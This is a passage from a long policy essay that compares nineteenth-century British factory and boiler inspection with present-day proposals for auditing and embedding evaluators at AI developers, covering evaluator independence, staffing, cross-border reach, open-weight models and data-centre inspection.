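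Perez argues that a power to stop AI systems is of little use without an enforceable right to the evidence. For example, on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. The government cited a known way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that rival models had similar abilities. Outsiders had no report like the factory inspectors' to help them judge who was right.

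Perez also examined 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where someone could have intervened but did not, the obstacle was usually a lack of legal authority for economic and social harms, and a lack of technical means for physical harms and for AI systems acting on their own. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact proportions are somewhat uncertain. If the pattern holds, a right of inspection would help most in cases like the bank's loan advice, and less where an AI agent is already out of control.

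### Models beyond the border

In 1833 the mill, its register and its workers were all in the inspector's district. An AI developer may have its engineers in San Francisco, its servers in Oregon and its customers in Berlin. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the AI Act covers any company that offers a system or model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and also systems whose output people use there. The Act therefore applies to this developer, but Article 75a limits the AI Office's right of entry to premises "located in the Union".

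Borders within the EU are a smaller obstacle. Regulation 2019/1020 (EUR-Lex, 2024) lets an authority in one member state ask an authority in another to obtain information that the first cannot get itself. The second authority must reply within 30 days, though it may refuse if the request is poorly supported or would seriously disrupt its own work. A German authority could use this procedure to reach records in Ireland, but a British authority investigating the bank in Leeds could not, because the procedure is only for member states.

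For a developer outside the EU, the Commission has to rely on remote access. It can address its demands to the developer's representative in the EU, much as a constable could serve a summons on a mill's manager instead of its owner. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it or bar its model from the EU market, but it cannot send anyone to collect the weights. How well these penalties work depends on how much the EU market is worth to the developer, and a smaller country acting alone would have less leverage. Reynolds's objection is therefore stronger for Britain than for the EU.

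Britain could lose access to foreign models even if it passed no law. When the American order came in June, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including customers in Britain, and did not restore them worldwide until 1 July. The British government hopes to settle the matter by agreement. Business Quarter reports that Britain will seek common standards and independent verification when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

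The clause Smith describes offers another way to reach the developer, through its British customer. An official who cannot walk into a data centre in Oregon can still visit a power company in Yorkshire, and a law could forbid that company to use a model whose developer refused to cooperate. This would put much of the burden on the power company, which did not build the model and might have no good substitute.

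None of this leverage works well on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Chinese companies are releasing more and more of them, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that they are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. An official in London can examine such a model without permission, which is better access than the law gives her to most other models. But if she finds a dangerous fault, the developer cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

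## Who appoints and pays inspectors, and how many sites they can cover

A right of entry achieves little if the inspector depends on the mill owners for his living or has too many mills to visit. The 1833 Act dealt with the first problem better than the second. With AI, independence is often the harder problem. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, but they choose many of their own examiners.

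### Horner and Stuart

Under section 17 of the 1833 Act, the Crown appointed the four inspectors and could dismiss them at will. Mill owners had no say in the choice and did not pay them. Each inspector ran his own district and, as Martin notes, answered only to the Home Secretary until 1878, when the service got its first chief inspector.

The inspectors owed their posts to politicians. Leonard Horner, who had served on the Royal Commission, became an inspector because Lord Melbourne let Francis Jeffrey, Scotland's chief law officer and an old friend of Horner's, fill a vacancy. Cawood writes that patrons at the time still routinely gave public offices to relatives and clients, even after fifty years of reform.

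Horner had spent about 25 years in the linen trade and four running the new University of London. As an inspector he earned £1,000 a year, when a professor at the university normally made about £300. He had to pay his travelling expenses out of his salary, so an inspector who stayed at home kept more of it than one who toured the mills. Horner toured them as often as he could, but he had a private income, and an inspector without one might have travelled less.

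On his tours Horner regularly had breakfast or dinner with the leading manufacturers, and he sometimes stayed the night in their houses. He had been in business himself and at first expected most owners to cooperate. When persuasion failed he took them to court, and some manufacturers publicly accused him of applying the law with malice. After his death, the leaders of the Lancashire spinners wrote to his daughters and praised his impartiality.

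James Stuart became an inspector in 1836 and had charge of Scotland until he died in 1849. Martin calls him "lax and possibly corrupt", and mill workers disliked him. He also seems to have resented Horner's standing. In 1848 he proposed changing the seating at the inspectors' meetings, where alphabetical order had always put Horner first. They drew lots, and Stuart got the first seat.

Horner and Stuart worked under the same Act, and neither needed a mill owner's goodwill to keep his job. Crown appointment allowed inspectors to be strict, as Horner was, but did not ensure it, and Stuart was not strict. The Home Secretary could have had Stuart removed at any time in those thirteen years but did not do so.

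### Private inspectors for steam boilers

Factory inspectors had no authority over the boilers that powered the mills. Many boilers were badly made, and the men in charge of them often did not understand them. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports 104 recorded explosions in the 1840s, which killed 209 people, and 483 in the 1860s, which killed 710. Better records and the spread of steam power explain part of the increase.

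Britain left the prevention of boiler explosions largely to private inspectors. In January 1855 William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer, set up an association of steam users that employed its own inspectors. It had invited 635 users, and 271 had enrolled. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The inspector sent his report to the member and filed a copy with the association, but the member could ignore its findings. Fairbairn said he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

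Insurance companies soon began to compete with the association. An insurer has good reason to look for faults, because it pays if the boiler bursts. But many steam users insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at risk the insurer sometimes did not inspect. The policies also left open who would compensate workers and neighbours injured in an explosion. If an insurer covered the bank in Leeds, it would likewise look hardest for faults that could lead to claims, and would have less reason to look for bad loan advice that customers never noticed.

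The private inspectors also opposed government inspection. MPs introduced bills for official inspection in 1869 and 1870, and directors of one insurance company travelled to London to lobby against the first. Parliament debated neither bill. A select committee then rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that steam users would take less care if someone else was checking. The select committee's chairman also sat on the committee of Fairbairn's association. Parliament passed an Act on boiler explosions in 1882, but the Act did not create regular state inspection.

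Bartrip's figures do not separate inspected boilers from the rest, so they do not show whether the private inspectors prevented explosions. The inspectors' reach was clearly poor, since more than half of the boiler users Fairbairn invited had not enrolled when the association began. Owners who took risks, such as putting bricks on the safety valve, were probably not among the first to join.

### Auditors whom the company hires

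Public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are the closest modern equivalent to the factory inspectors, because taxpayers fund them and developers do not choose their staff. But the Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees, whereas the 1833 inspectors did not need an owner's permission to enter a factory.

The United States has chosen something closer to the boiler associations. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched an accord with AI companies. The vice president said at the launch that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

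The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In early December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

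The commitments are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the audits. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract. It also chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audits.

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private firm measure their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and leaving the other 240 under the old one.

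The new system assigned auditors to plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat a sample of the measurements as a check. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, even when the same audit firm worked under both systems at once. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

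The researchers changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the new way of choosing and paying auditors and how much from the repeat measurements. The experiment also had two advantages that an AI audit would lack. A technician can compare smoke with a numerical limit, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody has yet set a standard for a rigorous AI audit. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, while the White House accord is voluntary.

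Even so, the experiment gives strong reason to worry about the accord. A plant in Gujarat could influence its auditor without promising a bonus for a clean report, because the auditor knew the plant could hire somebody else the following year. An AI company that hires its own auditor can influence it in the same way.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They resemble the resident officers whom manufacturers suggested for the mills in 1833. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares them to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whereas embedded evaluators work for private organisations that the AI company has agreed to admit.

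In his proposal of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that evaluators could also publish their main findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic editing them. Krywko adds that Anthropic could still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

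Six days later a group of twelve research organisations set out what they thought such evaluators needed. More than 100 people signed the letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has five conditions:

- The evaluator must be independent. The AI company may not own or govern it, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds.
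- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for a few stated reasons, such as privacy and security.
- The company must not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering report, and the evaluator's funding should be secure enough to survive one.
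- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

The first condition would still let a company pay its evaluator a flat fee. Fear of losing future work can influence an evaluator even when the fee does not depend on the findings, so the fourth condition is at least as important.

In September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The company announced its first pilots on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies the models' internal workings. The protocols for the pilots cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

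Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the pilot's terms fall well short of that. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for faults such as deception. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides any request for further access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

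Other terms protect Transluce. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and a place to work. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. Horner had no comparable way to bypass the Home Office when it told him to revise a report.

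Access to staff is more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

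Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

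An evaluator that refuses the AI company's money needs another source of funding. Bak-Coleman traces much of the funding for members of the AI Evaluator Forum to charities whose donors have also invested in AI companies, and finds that staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He argues that the public would not accept a similar arrangement for oil or tobacco. Most of this evidence concerns connections and does not show that any evaluator softened a report, but even correct findings are of limited use if the public distrusts them.

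The forum has a detailed standard for independence, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being given access again.

Some experts worry more about auditors befriending staff than about money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Horner's dinners are some evidence that an inspector can socialise with the people he inspects and still prosecute them. But Horner only visited,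 and his hosts could not refuse him entry the next time, whereas an embedded evaluator spends every day among the staff and needs the company's permission to come back.

| Examiner | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspector, 1833 | The Crown | The state | Parliament |
| Boiler inspector, 1855 | The steam users' association | Members, by subscription | The boiler's owner, by joining |
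| Britain's AI Security Institute | The government | The state | The developer, by agreement |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | The company |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | Transluce, with equipment and computing from OpenAI | OpenAI |

### Mills per inspector

The four inspectors had about 3,000 textile mills between them by the usual estimate, or 750 each. An inspector working six days a week would have had to visit two or three mills a day to see each one once a year, and his district might cover several counties. If there were closer to 4,000 mills, he would have had to visit more than three a day.

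Martin counts eight assistants in 1833, which lowers the average to 250 mills per officer. That average overstates the assistants' help, because they could not enter the manufacturing rooms. The 1844 Act opened every room to them, and by 1845 there were fifteen assistants. The number of officers who could watch a child at work had therefore risen from four to nineteen, mostly because Parliament changed the rules on entry.

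The number of sub-inspectors rose to 20 in 1864, 35 in 1868 and 55 in 1878. Martin says there were never enough. The inspectors also made poor use of the ones they had. Horner left his sub-inspectors few important decisions and personally chose which cases to prosecute. The other early inspectors were just as reluctant to delegate, and in 1876 a Royal Commission criticised the resulting inefficiency.

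Britain's AI Security Institute has about 100 technical specialists. In 2025 the European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators and predates the Office's enforcement powers, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

The British institute would have about 17 specialists per company if it examined only the six companies in the White House accord. No factory inspector had a ratio like that, but there is much more to inspect at an AI developer than at a cotton mill. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and that METR's first assessment there will focus on a single large training run.

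Deployers are a different problem because there are so many of them. A factory inspector who visited one mill learned almost nothing about the next, whereas an examiner who checks a developer's model learns something about every system that uses it. But she does not learn what instructions a bank has written for its system or which customer records the system can search. If Britain had 75,000 organisations whose AI systems deserved their own check, each of the Institute's specialists would have 750 to cover, the same number as an inspector in 1833.

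An examiner of AI systems would at least save the travelling time, since software could send test questions to many banks in a morning, but she would still have to judge the answers.

### Workshops and open-weight models

The early inspectors could find mills by their steam engines' chimneys and the noise of their machinery. In 1867 Parliament extended the law to small workshops, most of which had no chimney or loud machinery. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982), also by Bartrip, quotes the definition of a workshop as "any room or place whatever, whether in the open air or ...". The definition applied only if a child, young person or woman was doing handicraft there and the employer had the right of access and control.

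A definition that broad could include a back kitchen where three girls sewed gloves for an employer. Parliament gave enforcement to local authorities, many of which did very little, and in 1871 transferred it to the factory inspectors, who were already short of staff. The 20 sub-inspectors they gained between 1868 and 1878 had to cover the workshops as well as the factories.

Open-weight models create a similar difficulty because people can download them and run them in an office or a spare bedroom. The requests don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer has no record of them. An authority could require people to register such systems, much as the 1844 Act required factory owners to notify the inspectors' office, but people with something to hide would be the least likely to comply.

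The AI case is harder in some ways. Neighbours could see children going into a workshop every morning, but a computer running an open-weight model looks like any other. One person with a private copy of a model could also use it to defraud thousands of people, whereas a workshop could harm only the few who worked in it.

Open-weight models are easier to inspect than workshops in one respect, because every workshop was different but all copies of a model are identical when people download them. An examiner who tests the model once, preferably before its release, learns something about every copy. Her findings become less reliable as users retrain their copies or remove the safeguards, and she has no list of the users who have done so.

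## What visits to a mill could not show: ages and working hours

The 1833 inspectors could enter any working mill, but nobody could tell by looking how old a child was or how long she had been working that day. Parliament eventually solved the problem of hours by rewriting the rule, but it found no such solution for age, and the inspectors had to wait for better records.

### Age certificates

Civil registration of births began in England in 1837, so no nine-year-old in a mill could have shown a birth certificate before 1846. Baptismal records were a poor substitute. *Gender bias in nineteenth-century England*, a study of factory children's heights, points out that the law did not require baptism and that many Nonconformists did not baptise young children. Some parents offered scraps cut from family Bibles, often visibly altered. Kirby (2014), in *Certifying Surgeons, Children's Ages and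 Physical Growth*, writes that the new inspectors soon found the age clauses "largely inoperable".

Under the Factories Act 1833, a child had to appear in person before a surgeon or physician, who certified that she had "the ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a child of at least nine. An inspector or magistrate had to countersign the certificate within three months, but did not have to see the child. For most families the more important age was thirteen, when a child could start working twelve hours a day instead of nine. Section 14 required a certificate "in proof" of that age and let the inspectors decide its form.

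Families had a financial motive to overstate their children's ages. Hutchins and Harrison cite evidence from 1837–8 that the wages of children old enough to work the full day had recently risen from 2s. 2d. to 4s. 8d. a week. Mill owners had little reason to check a child's age closely, because the Act treated the surgeon's certificate as sufficient evidence of it.

The most common fraud was to send an older child to the surgeon and give the certificate to a younger one. One certificate could be used for a hundred children in this way. A boy in Glasgow went from doctor to doctor collecting certificates, which he sold for a shilling or two each. In May 1836 the MP J. S. Poulter told the Commons that he could name children of eleven whom surgeons had certified as thirteen (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors*).

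The inspector for Manchester advised his surgeons to keep copies of their certificates and take them round the mills to check against the children at work. This could expose a borrowed certificate only if the surgeon remembered the child or had noted something to recognise her by.

Near Bury, Leonard Horner found an eleven-year-old girl whose certificate, issued when she was little more than nine, gave her age as thirteen. In *Inspectors of Factories*, Horner reports that he took the certificate to the surgeon who had signed it. The surgeon could not explain it after so long, and Horner, who thought him respectable, concluded that someone had obtained it by fraud. He supposed that the girl had been absent or hidden during earlier visits, since news of an inspector travelled quickly. Her father had known all along, but Horner believed that the mill's owner knew nothing about it.

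### Height and teeth

Horner looked for evidence of age that a surgeon could measure, so he told his surgeons to rely on height, strength and general appearance rather than on any document. Unless a child was unusually muscular, she had to stand at least 3 feet 10 inches without shoes to pass for nine, and a little over 4 feet 3 inches to pass for thirteen. Recording the child's height also made it harder to transfer the certificate to a smaller child.

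Some parents responded by stuffing cotton into their children's stockings, which added an inch or slightly more, according to *The Teeth a Test of Age*, a pamphlet that the London dentist Saunders addressed to Parliament in 1837. Horner's minimum height rose by less than an inch and a half a year on average between the ages of nine and thirteen, so the cotton could make a child pass for most of a year older.

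Even without cheating, height was a weak guide to age. Saunders measured two boys at London's Foundling Hospital, one aged eight years and four months and the other three months older. The younger boy was five and a half inches taller, about the difference between Horner's minimum heights for ages nine and thirteen. He would have passed as nine, and the older boy, whom Saunders thought much stronger, would have failed.

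Saunders also complained that the minimum height for nine-year-olds was too low, since other observers put the average height at that age at 4 feet or more. But a minimum set at the average would have turned away about half of the children who really were nine. Horner could turn away fewer of them only by setting a lower minimum, which would let in more eight-year-olds.

To develop a test for lies about age, Horner asked surgeons across the northern textile districts in October 1836 to measure working-class children whose ages they knew with "tolerable certainty". They sent him the heights of 16,402 children aged eight to fourteen. Heights varied so much among children of the same stated age that he suspected most of the ages had come from the children or their parents, and so might be false.

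*Gender bias in nineteenth-century England* casts less doubt on the ages. It finds that the heights varied slightly less than those of modern children, and suggests that Horner did not know how much height normally varies among children of the same age. If that is right, the survey was more reliable than he feared, but height could never have been a good test of age.

Saunders thought teeth would work better. The second set comes through in a fairly regular order, and nobody can fake it by padding a stocking. A child of nine should have eight permanent incisors and four permanent molars, and a child of thirteen should have nearly all of the second set, including the back molars. He examined 1,046 children in London schools and institutions:

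| Stated age | Children examined | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, requiring every expected tooth | 708 | 389 (55%) | 319 (45%) |
| Nine, counting a fourth tooth as present if the other three were well grown | 708 | 530 (75%) | 178 (25%) |
| Thirteen | 338 | 294 (87%) | 44 (13%) |

The test made a quarter of the nine-year-olds look too young, though never by more than a year. An unsigned medical review of 1838, also called *The Teeth a Test of Age*, treated this as proof that the test was better than any other yet proposed. But Saunders had examined only children who were supposed to be nine or thirteen, so his figures do not show how many eight-year-olds would pass as nine or how many twelve-year-olds would pass as thirteen. An inspector needed to know that to protect children. Relaxing the test so that more nine-year-olds passed presumably let more eight-year-olds pass too.

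Saunders also had to trust the schools' records. When he found a girl whose stated age was nine but who had the teeth of a thirteen-year-old, he supposed the stated age was wrong, but he had no register to check it against. His test did not stop a girl from using her older sister's certificate, either.

Horner accepted that teeth might show age better than height, but objected that teeth were a poor guide to strength. He thought the law should keep weak children from long hours, and told surgeons they could certify a child as thirteen even if they knew she was twelve, provided she was as well developed as an ordinary thirteen-year-old. Saunders replied that a large child who was still growing needed more protection, because growth already used up much of her strength.

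According to Hansard, Lord John Russell, the Home Secretary, told the Commons on 20 March 1837 that the law officers had examined Horner's rule. They thought it contrary to the spirit of the Act to judge by strength and appearance alone and ignore other evidence of a child's real age. Russell ordered Horner to follow their opinion, but Martin shows that Horner was still giving his surgeons much the same rule in the 1850s.

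### Fifteen hours in which to work twelve

The 1833 Act let people aged thirteen to seventeen work twelve hours a day, at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. Owners could choose when these workers ate and rested. Children under thirteen had a shorter day, which owners could also spread across the fifteen hours.

In 1840 Horner told a Commons select committee which of these rules he could enforce. Competition between manufacturers helped to prevent illegal work at night, because rivals could see when a mill was running late, but it did not stop manufacturers from overworking children during the day. Hutchins and Harrison quote his evidence that "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other". He thought that about nine mills in ten obeyed the twelve-hour limit for older children, but that the limit for younger ones was almost impossible to check when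 they worked at irregular times.

For the younger children he recommended two sets, one working before dinner and the other after it. Parliament introduced this half-time system in 1844, cutting their day to six and a half hours, or allowing ten hours on three alternate days instead. In a half-time mill, an inspector who saw the same child at work in the morning and again in the afternoon had good evidence of a breach without timing anyone.

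Women and older children remained on the longer day. The *Ten Hours Act* of 1847 cut their limit from twelve hours to ten, with full effect from May 1848, but did not change the fifteen-hour span. Men over eighteen had no limit. An owner who wanted to run his machines for more than ten hours could use the false relay, keeping the men at work and rotating their helpers.

### An invented relay

Suppose a mill in 1849 runs from 6 a.m. to 7.30 p.m. and stops for breakfast from 8 to 8.30 and for dinner from 12.30 to 1.30. The machines therefore run for twelve hours, and each woman must have two hours off besides her meals. Ann starts after breakfast and Dinah goes home at 5.30, so they both work ten hours. Betty and Clara work all twelve. An inspector might call at any of these times:

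| Time of visit | At the machines | The manager's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. | Betty, Clara, Dinah | Ann starts at 8.30 |
| 9.30 a.m. | All four | Betty and Clara will have their two hours off later |
| 2.30 p.m. | All four | Betty and Clara had their time off this morning |
| 6.30 p.m. | Ann, Betty, Clara | Dinah has gone home, and the others had time off earlier |

Each explanation describes a lawful day. Betty and Clara do not pass ten hours until 5.30, and at 6.30 the room looks much as it did at 9.30. Even if the inspector called at 9.30, 2.30 and 6.30 on the same day, the manager could say the women had been off between 3.30 and 5.30. To disprove this, the inspector would have to watch them for most of the day or persuade them to testify against their employer. The mill's time register would show whatever the owner had entered.

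Real mills had hundreds of workers and could change the rota every day. The manager of one of the largest mills in Manchester told Horner, "If there were twenty inspectors we could defy them all". Horner counted 114 mills in his district working by relays in 1849. Most ran from 6 a.m. to 7.30 p.m., as in the example above, but some used the whole fifteen hours.

The relay system was hard even on workers who got their full time off. A visitor to Stalybridge in 1850 found 335 women and young people working by relays in one factory. The mill sent them out at odd times in all weathers, and some lived two miles away, too far to make use of a break of half an hour or an hour.

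### *Ryder v Mills*

The inspectors believed that Parliament had already banned false relays. Under section 26 of the 1844 Act, the hours of every protected worker in a mill counted from when the first child or young person started in the morning. If Betty was seventeen and started at six, Ann's ten hours also began at six, even though she was still at home, and with meal breaks they ended at 5.30. On this reading, it was illegal for Ann, Betty or Clara to be working at 6.30, and the inspector did not need to know when any of them had rested.

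The government's law officers agreed, but many magistrates did not. Hansard's *House Of Commons* records a complaint that Bradford's magistrates took one view and Manchester's another, until nobody knew what the law was. Horner reported that after one bench dismissed the same case three times, he could not stop any mill in its area from using relays. Owners who kept to ten hours accused him of tolerating competitors who did not, and those competitors resented his prosecutions.

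In August 1848 the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, advised the inspectors not to prosecute over relays when they had no reason to believe that anyone had worked too long. The advice was little help, because relays made it nearly impossible to find out whether anyone had. The English inspectors replied that Grey could not suspend an Act of Parliament, and went on prosecuting. James Stuart in Scotland refused to join them, arguing that they cared too much about the letter of the law.

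Horner finally brought a test case, *Ryder v Mills*, before the Court of Exchequer, and lost. Baron Parke ruled that the Act's wording was not strict enough to carry out what the court "strongly conjectured" Parliament had intended. R. W. Cooke-Taylor, a later factory inspector quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*, thought the defect was that Parliament had never fixed the times between which the ten hours had to be worked.

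Grey received a transcript of the judgment on 12 February 1850, just as he was entering the Commons. Hansard records that Lord Ashley asked him for a new law that same day. It also records that on 14 March Lord Stanley, who had never expected much from the *Ten Hours Act*, told the Lords that relays and the judgment had denied women and children the free time Parliament meant them to have.

### The normal day

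Ashley first tried to repair section 26 with a new clause, but a conference of lawyers decided that no single clause would work without new rules on mealtimes. Grey proposed instead that women and young people could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. On Saturdays they would have to stop at 2 p.m. One of Horner's colleagues had already told the government that "nothing but one uniform set of hours" in each mill could protect these workers.

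The new timetable allowed ten and a half hours' work on weekdays and sixty hours a week, two more than the *Ten Hours Act* allowed. Some campaigners called Ashley a traitor for accepting it. Delegates of the workers' committees met in Manchester that May and decided to press for a ten-hour day, but not to endanger the bill if they failed. They thought a fixed working day was important enough to accept the longer hours for the time being.

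Parliament passed Grey's measure in 1850 but left out children under thirteen. Ashley's amendment to include them failed by thirty votes and then by one, because opponents suspected that he wanted to limit the hours of men, who could not run the machines without children's help. That year the inspectors found that 257 mills kept 3,742 children at work to help the men after the women and young people had gone home. An Act of 1853 then barred children from working before 6 a.m. or after 6 p.m.

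In the invented mill, an inspector who arrived at 6.30 p.m. would now need to see only that Ann, Betty and Clara were at their machines. If the mill had chosen to start at six, all three were working illegally, however much rest they had taken. A lit window alone did not prove a violation, because men over eighteen could lawfully work late. But these men were only about a quarter of the textile workforce in 1850, so a mill that ran every night until 7.30 was almost certainly using other workers too. Anyone could also stand at the gate and see who came out.

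Owners soon began what the inspectors called "nibbling". They started work a few minutes before six, finished a few minutes late, and trimmed both ends of the meal breaks. The inspectors reckoned that an owner could gain a month's work a year this way, which comes to about fifty minutes a day, or eight or nine minutes at each of the six points where work started or stopped. Horner complained that an owner could post a lookout, then stop the engine and send the workers out when the inspector appeared. Even so, an owner who had once been able to take two extra hours from Betty at once now had to take extra time a few minutes at a time.

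### What a visible rule costs

Parliament could not observe workers' ages or hours directly, so it relied on substitutes, using a surgeon's judgement of strength for age and a starting time for hours. Parents and owners learned to get round both. Parliament then changed the hours offence by forbidding women to be at work after a certain time, so inspectors no longer had to prove how long a woman had worked.

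The rule now covered people who were not being overworked. Ann worked ten hours and started at 8.30, which might have suited her, but after 1850 she could not keep that timetable. The rule also missed some harm, because it did not protect men or cover work at home. *Gender bias in nineteenth-century England* finds that factory girls' growth fell further behind modern standards than boys' did, and suggests that housework on top of mill work was the most likely cause, though it has no direct evidence for this.

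In 1853 the MP John Cobbett proposed an even more visible rule: stopping the engines of all mills from 5.30 p.m. until 6 a.m. Anyone within earshot could have checked whether a mill was complying. The rule would also have sent the men home, as Cobbett openly intended. He had to withdraw the bill, and in 1855 the Commons refused by eight votes to let him bring in another.

Parliament could have treated age in the same way, by banning anyone under 3 feet 10 inches from the mills, which an inspector could have enforced with a measuring stick. But the rule would have shut out small ten-year-olds and let in tall seven-year-olds, and those mistakes would have been far more serious than making Ann start earlier. Making a rule easier to check is worthwhile only when what an inspector can see is closely tied to the harm.

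### A visible rule for the bank

Any single reply from the Leeds bank's system may look reasonable, just as each moment of Betty's day looked lawful. Even if an examiner finds that customers with foreign-sounding names get worse loan advice overall, the bank can dispute the cause.

Suppose Parliament instead required the bank to publish a list of the facts its system may use, such as income, existing debts and the size of the loan. Any two customers who gave the same facts on the same day would have to receive the same decision and interest rate. Two neighbours could then discover a breach by comparing their offers, and an official could check for one by using two accounts that differed only in surname. One unequal pair would prove a breach, and nobody would have to show why the system had treated them differently.

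The bank could most easily get round this by making the list very long. If the system could use forty facts, including the exact balance of every account, hardly any two customers would match, and the rule would almost never apply. The false relay worked in much the same way, by giving every worker a different working day. Parliament would need to limit the list and put the facts into broad bands, so that, for instance, everyone earning between £30,000 and £35,000 counted as earning the same.

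The drawback of those bands is that a customer at the top of one might be a safer borrower than a customer at the bottom, yet would pay the same rate. The bank would also have to stop its system from varying offers at random, even if the variation favoured nobody. The rule should not restrict the wording of replies, since it would be absurd to forbid a simpler explanation for someone who needed one.

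But that exception would leave room for harm. The system could offer two customers the same rate but encourage only one to apply. It could also use a permitted fact that is closely related to ethnic origin, such as a postcode, while treating everyone in the same postcode equally. The rule would usefully catch a bank whose system quoted different rates to people with different surnames, but an examiner would still have to compare a great many replies to find the other kinds of unfairness.

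## What a visit to an AI company can and cannot show

An examiner can compare the bank's replies from her own desk. She would learn other things by visiting the office in California where the developer builds the loan adviser, the data centre in Ireland where it runs and the bank in Leeds where people use it. Suppose she may enter all three, though no official now has that right in all three countries.

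### The data centre

In Ireland the inspector can at least count the long rows of racks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could check at such a site, though it concerns treaties that would restrict the training of new models rather than their use. Inspectors could compare the chips' identification numbers with a declared inventory, work out the site's total computing capacity, and look for signs of tampering. If the law required chips to log their activity, inspectors could read the logs too. An operator might respond by hiding chips or falsifying the logs. Nuclear inspectors put numbered seals on stored material so that they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has disturbed it.

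Physical security is easier to judge in person, because the examiner can see who gets through the doors and how staff handle the machines that store the weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

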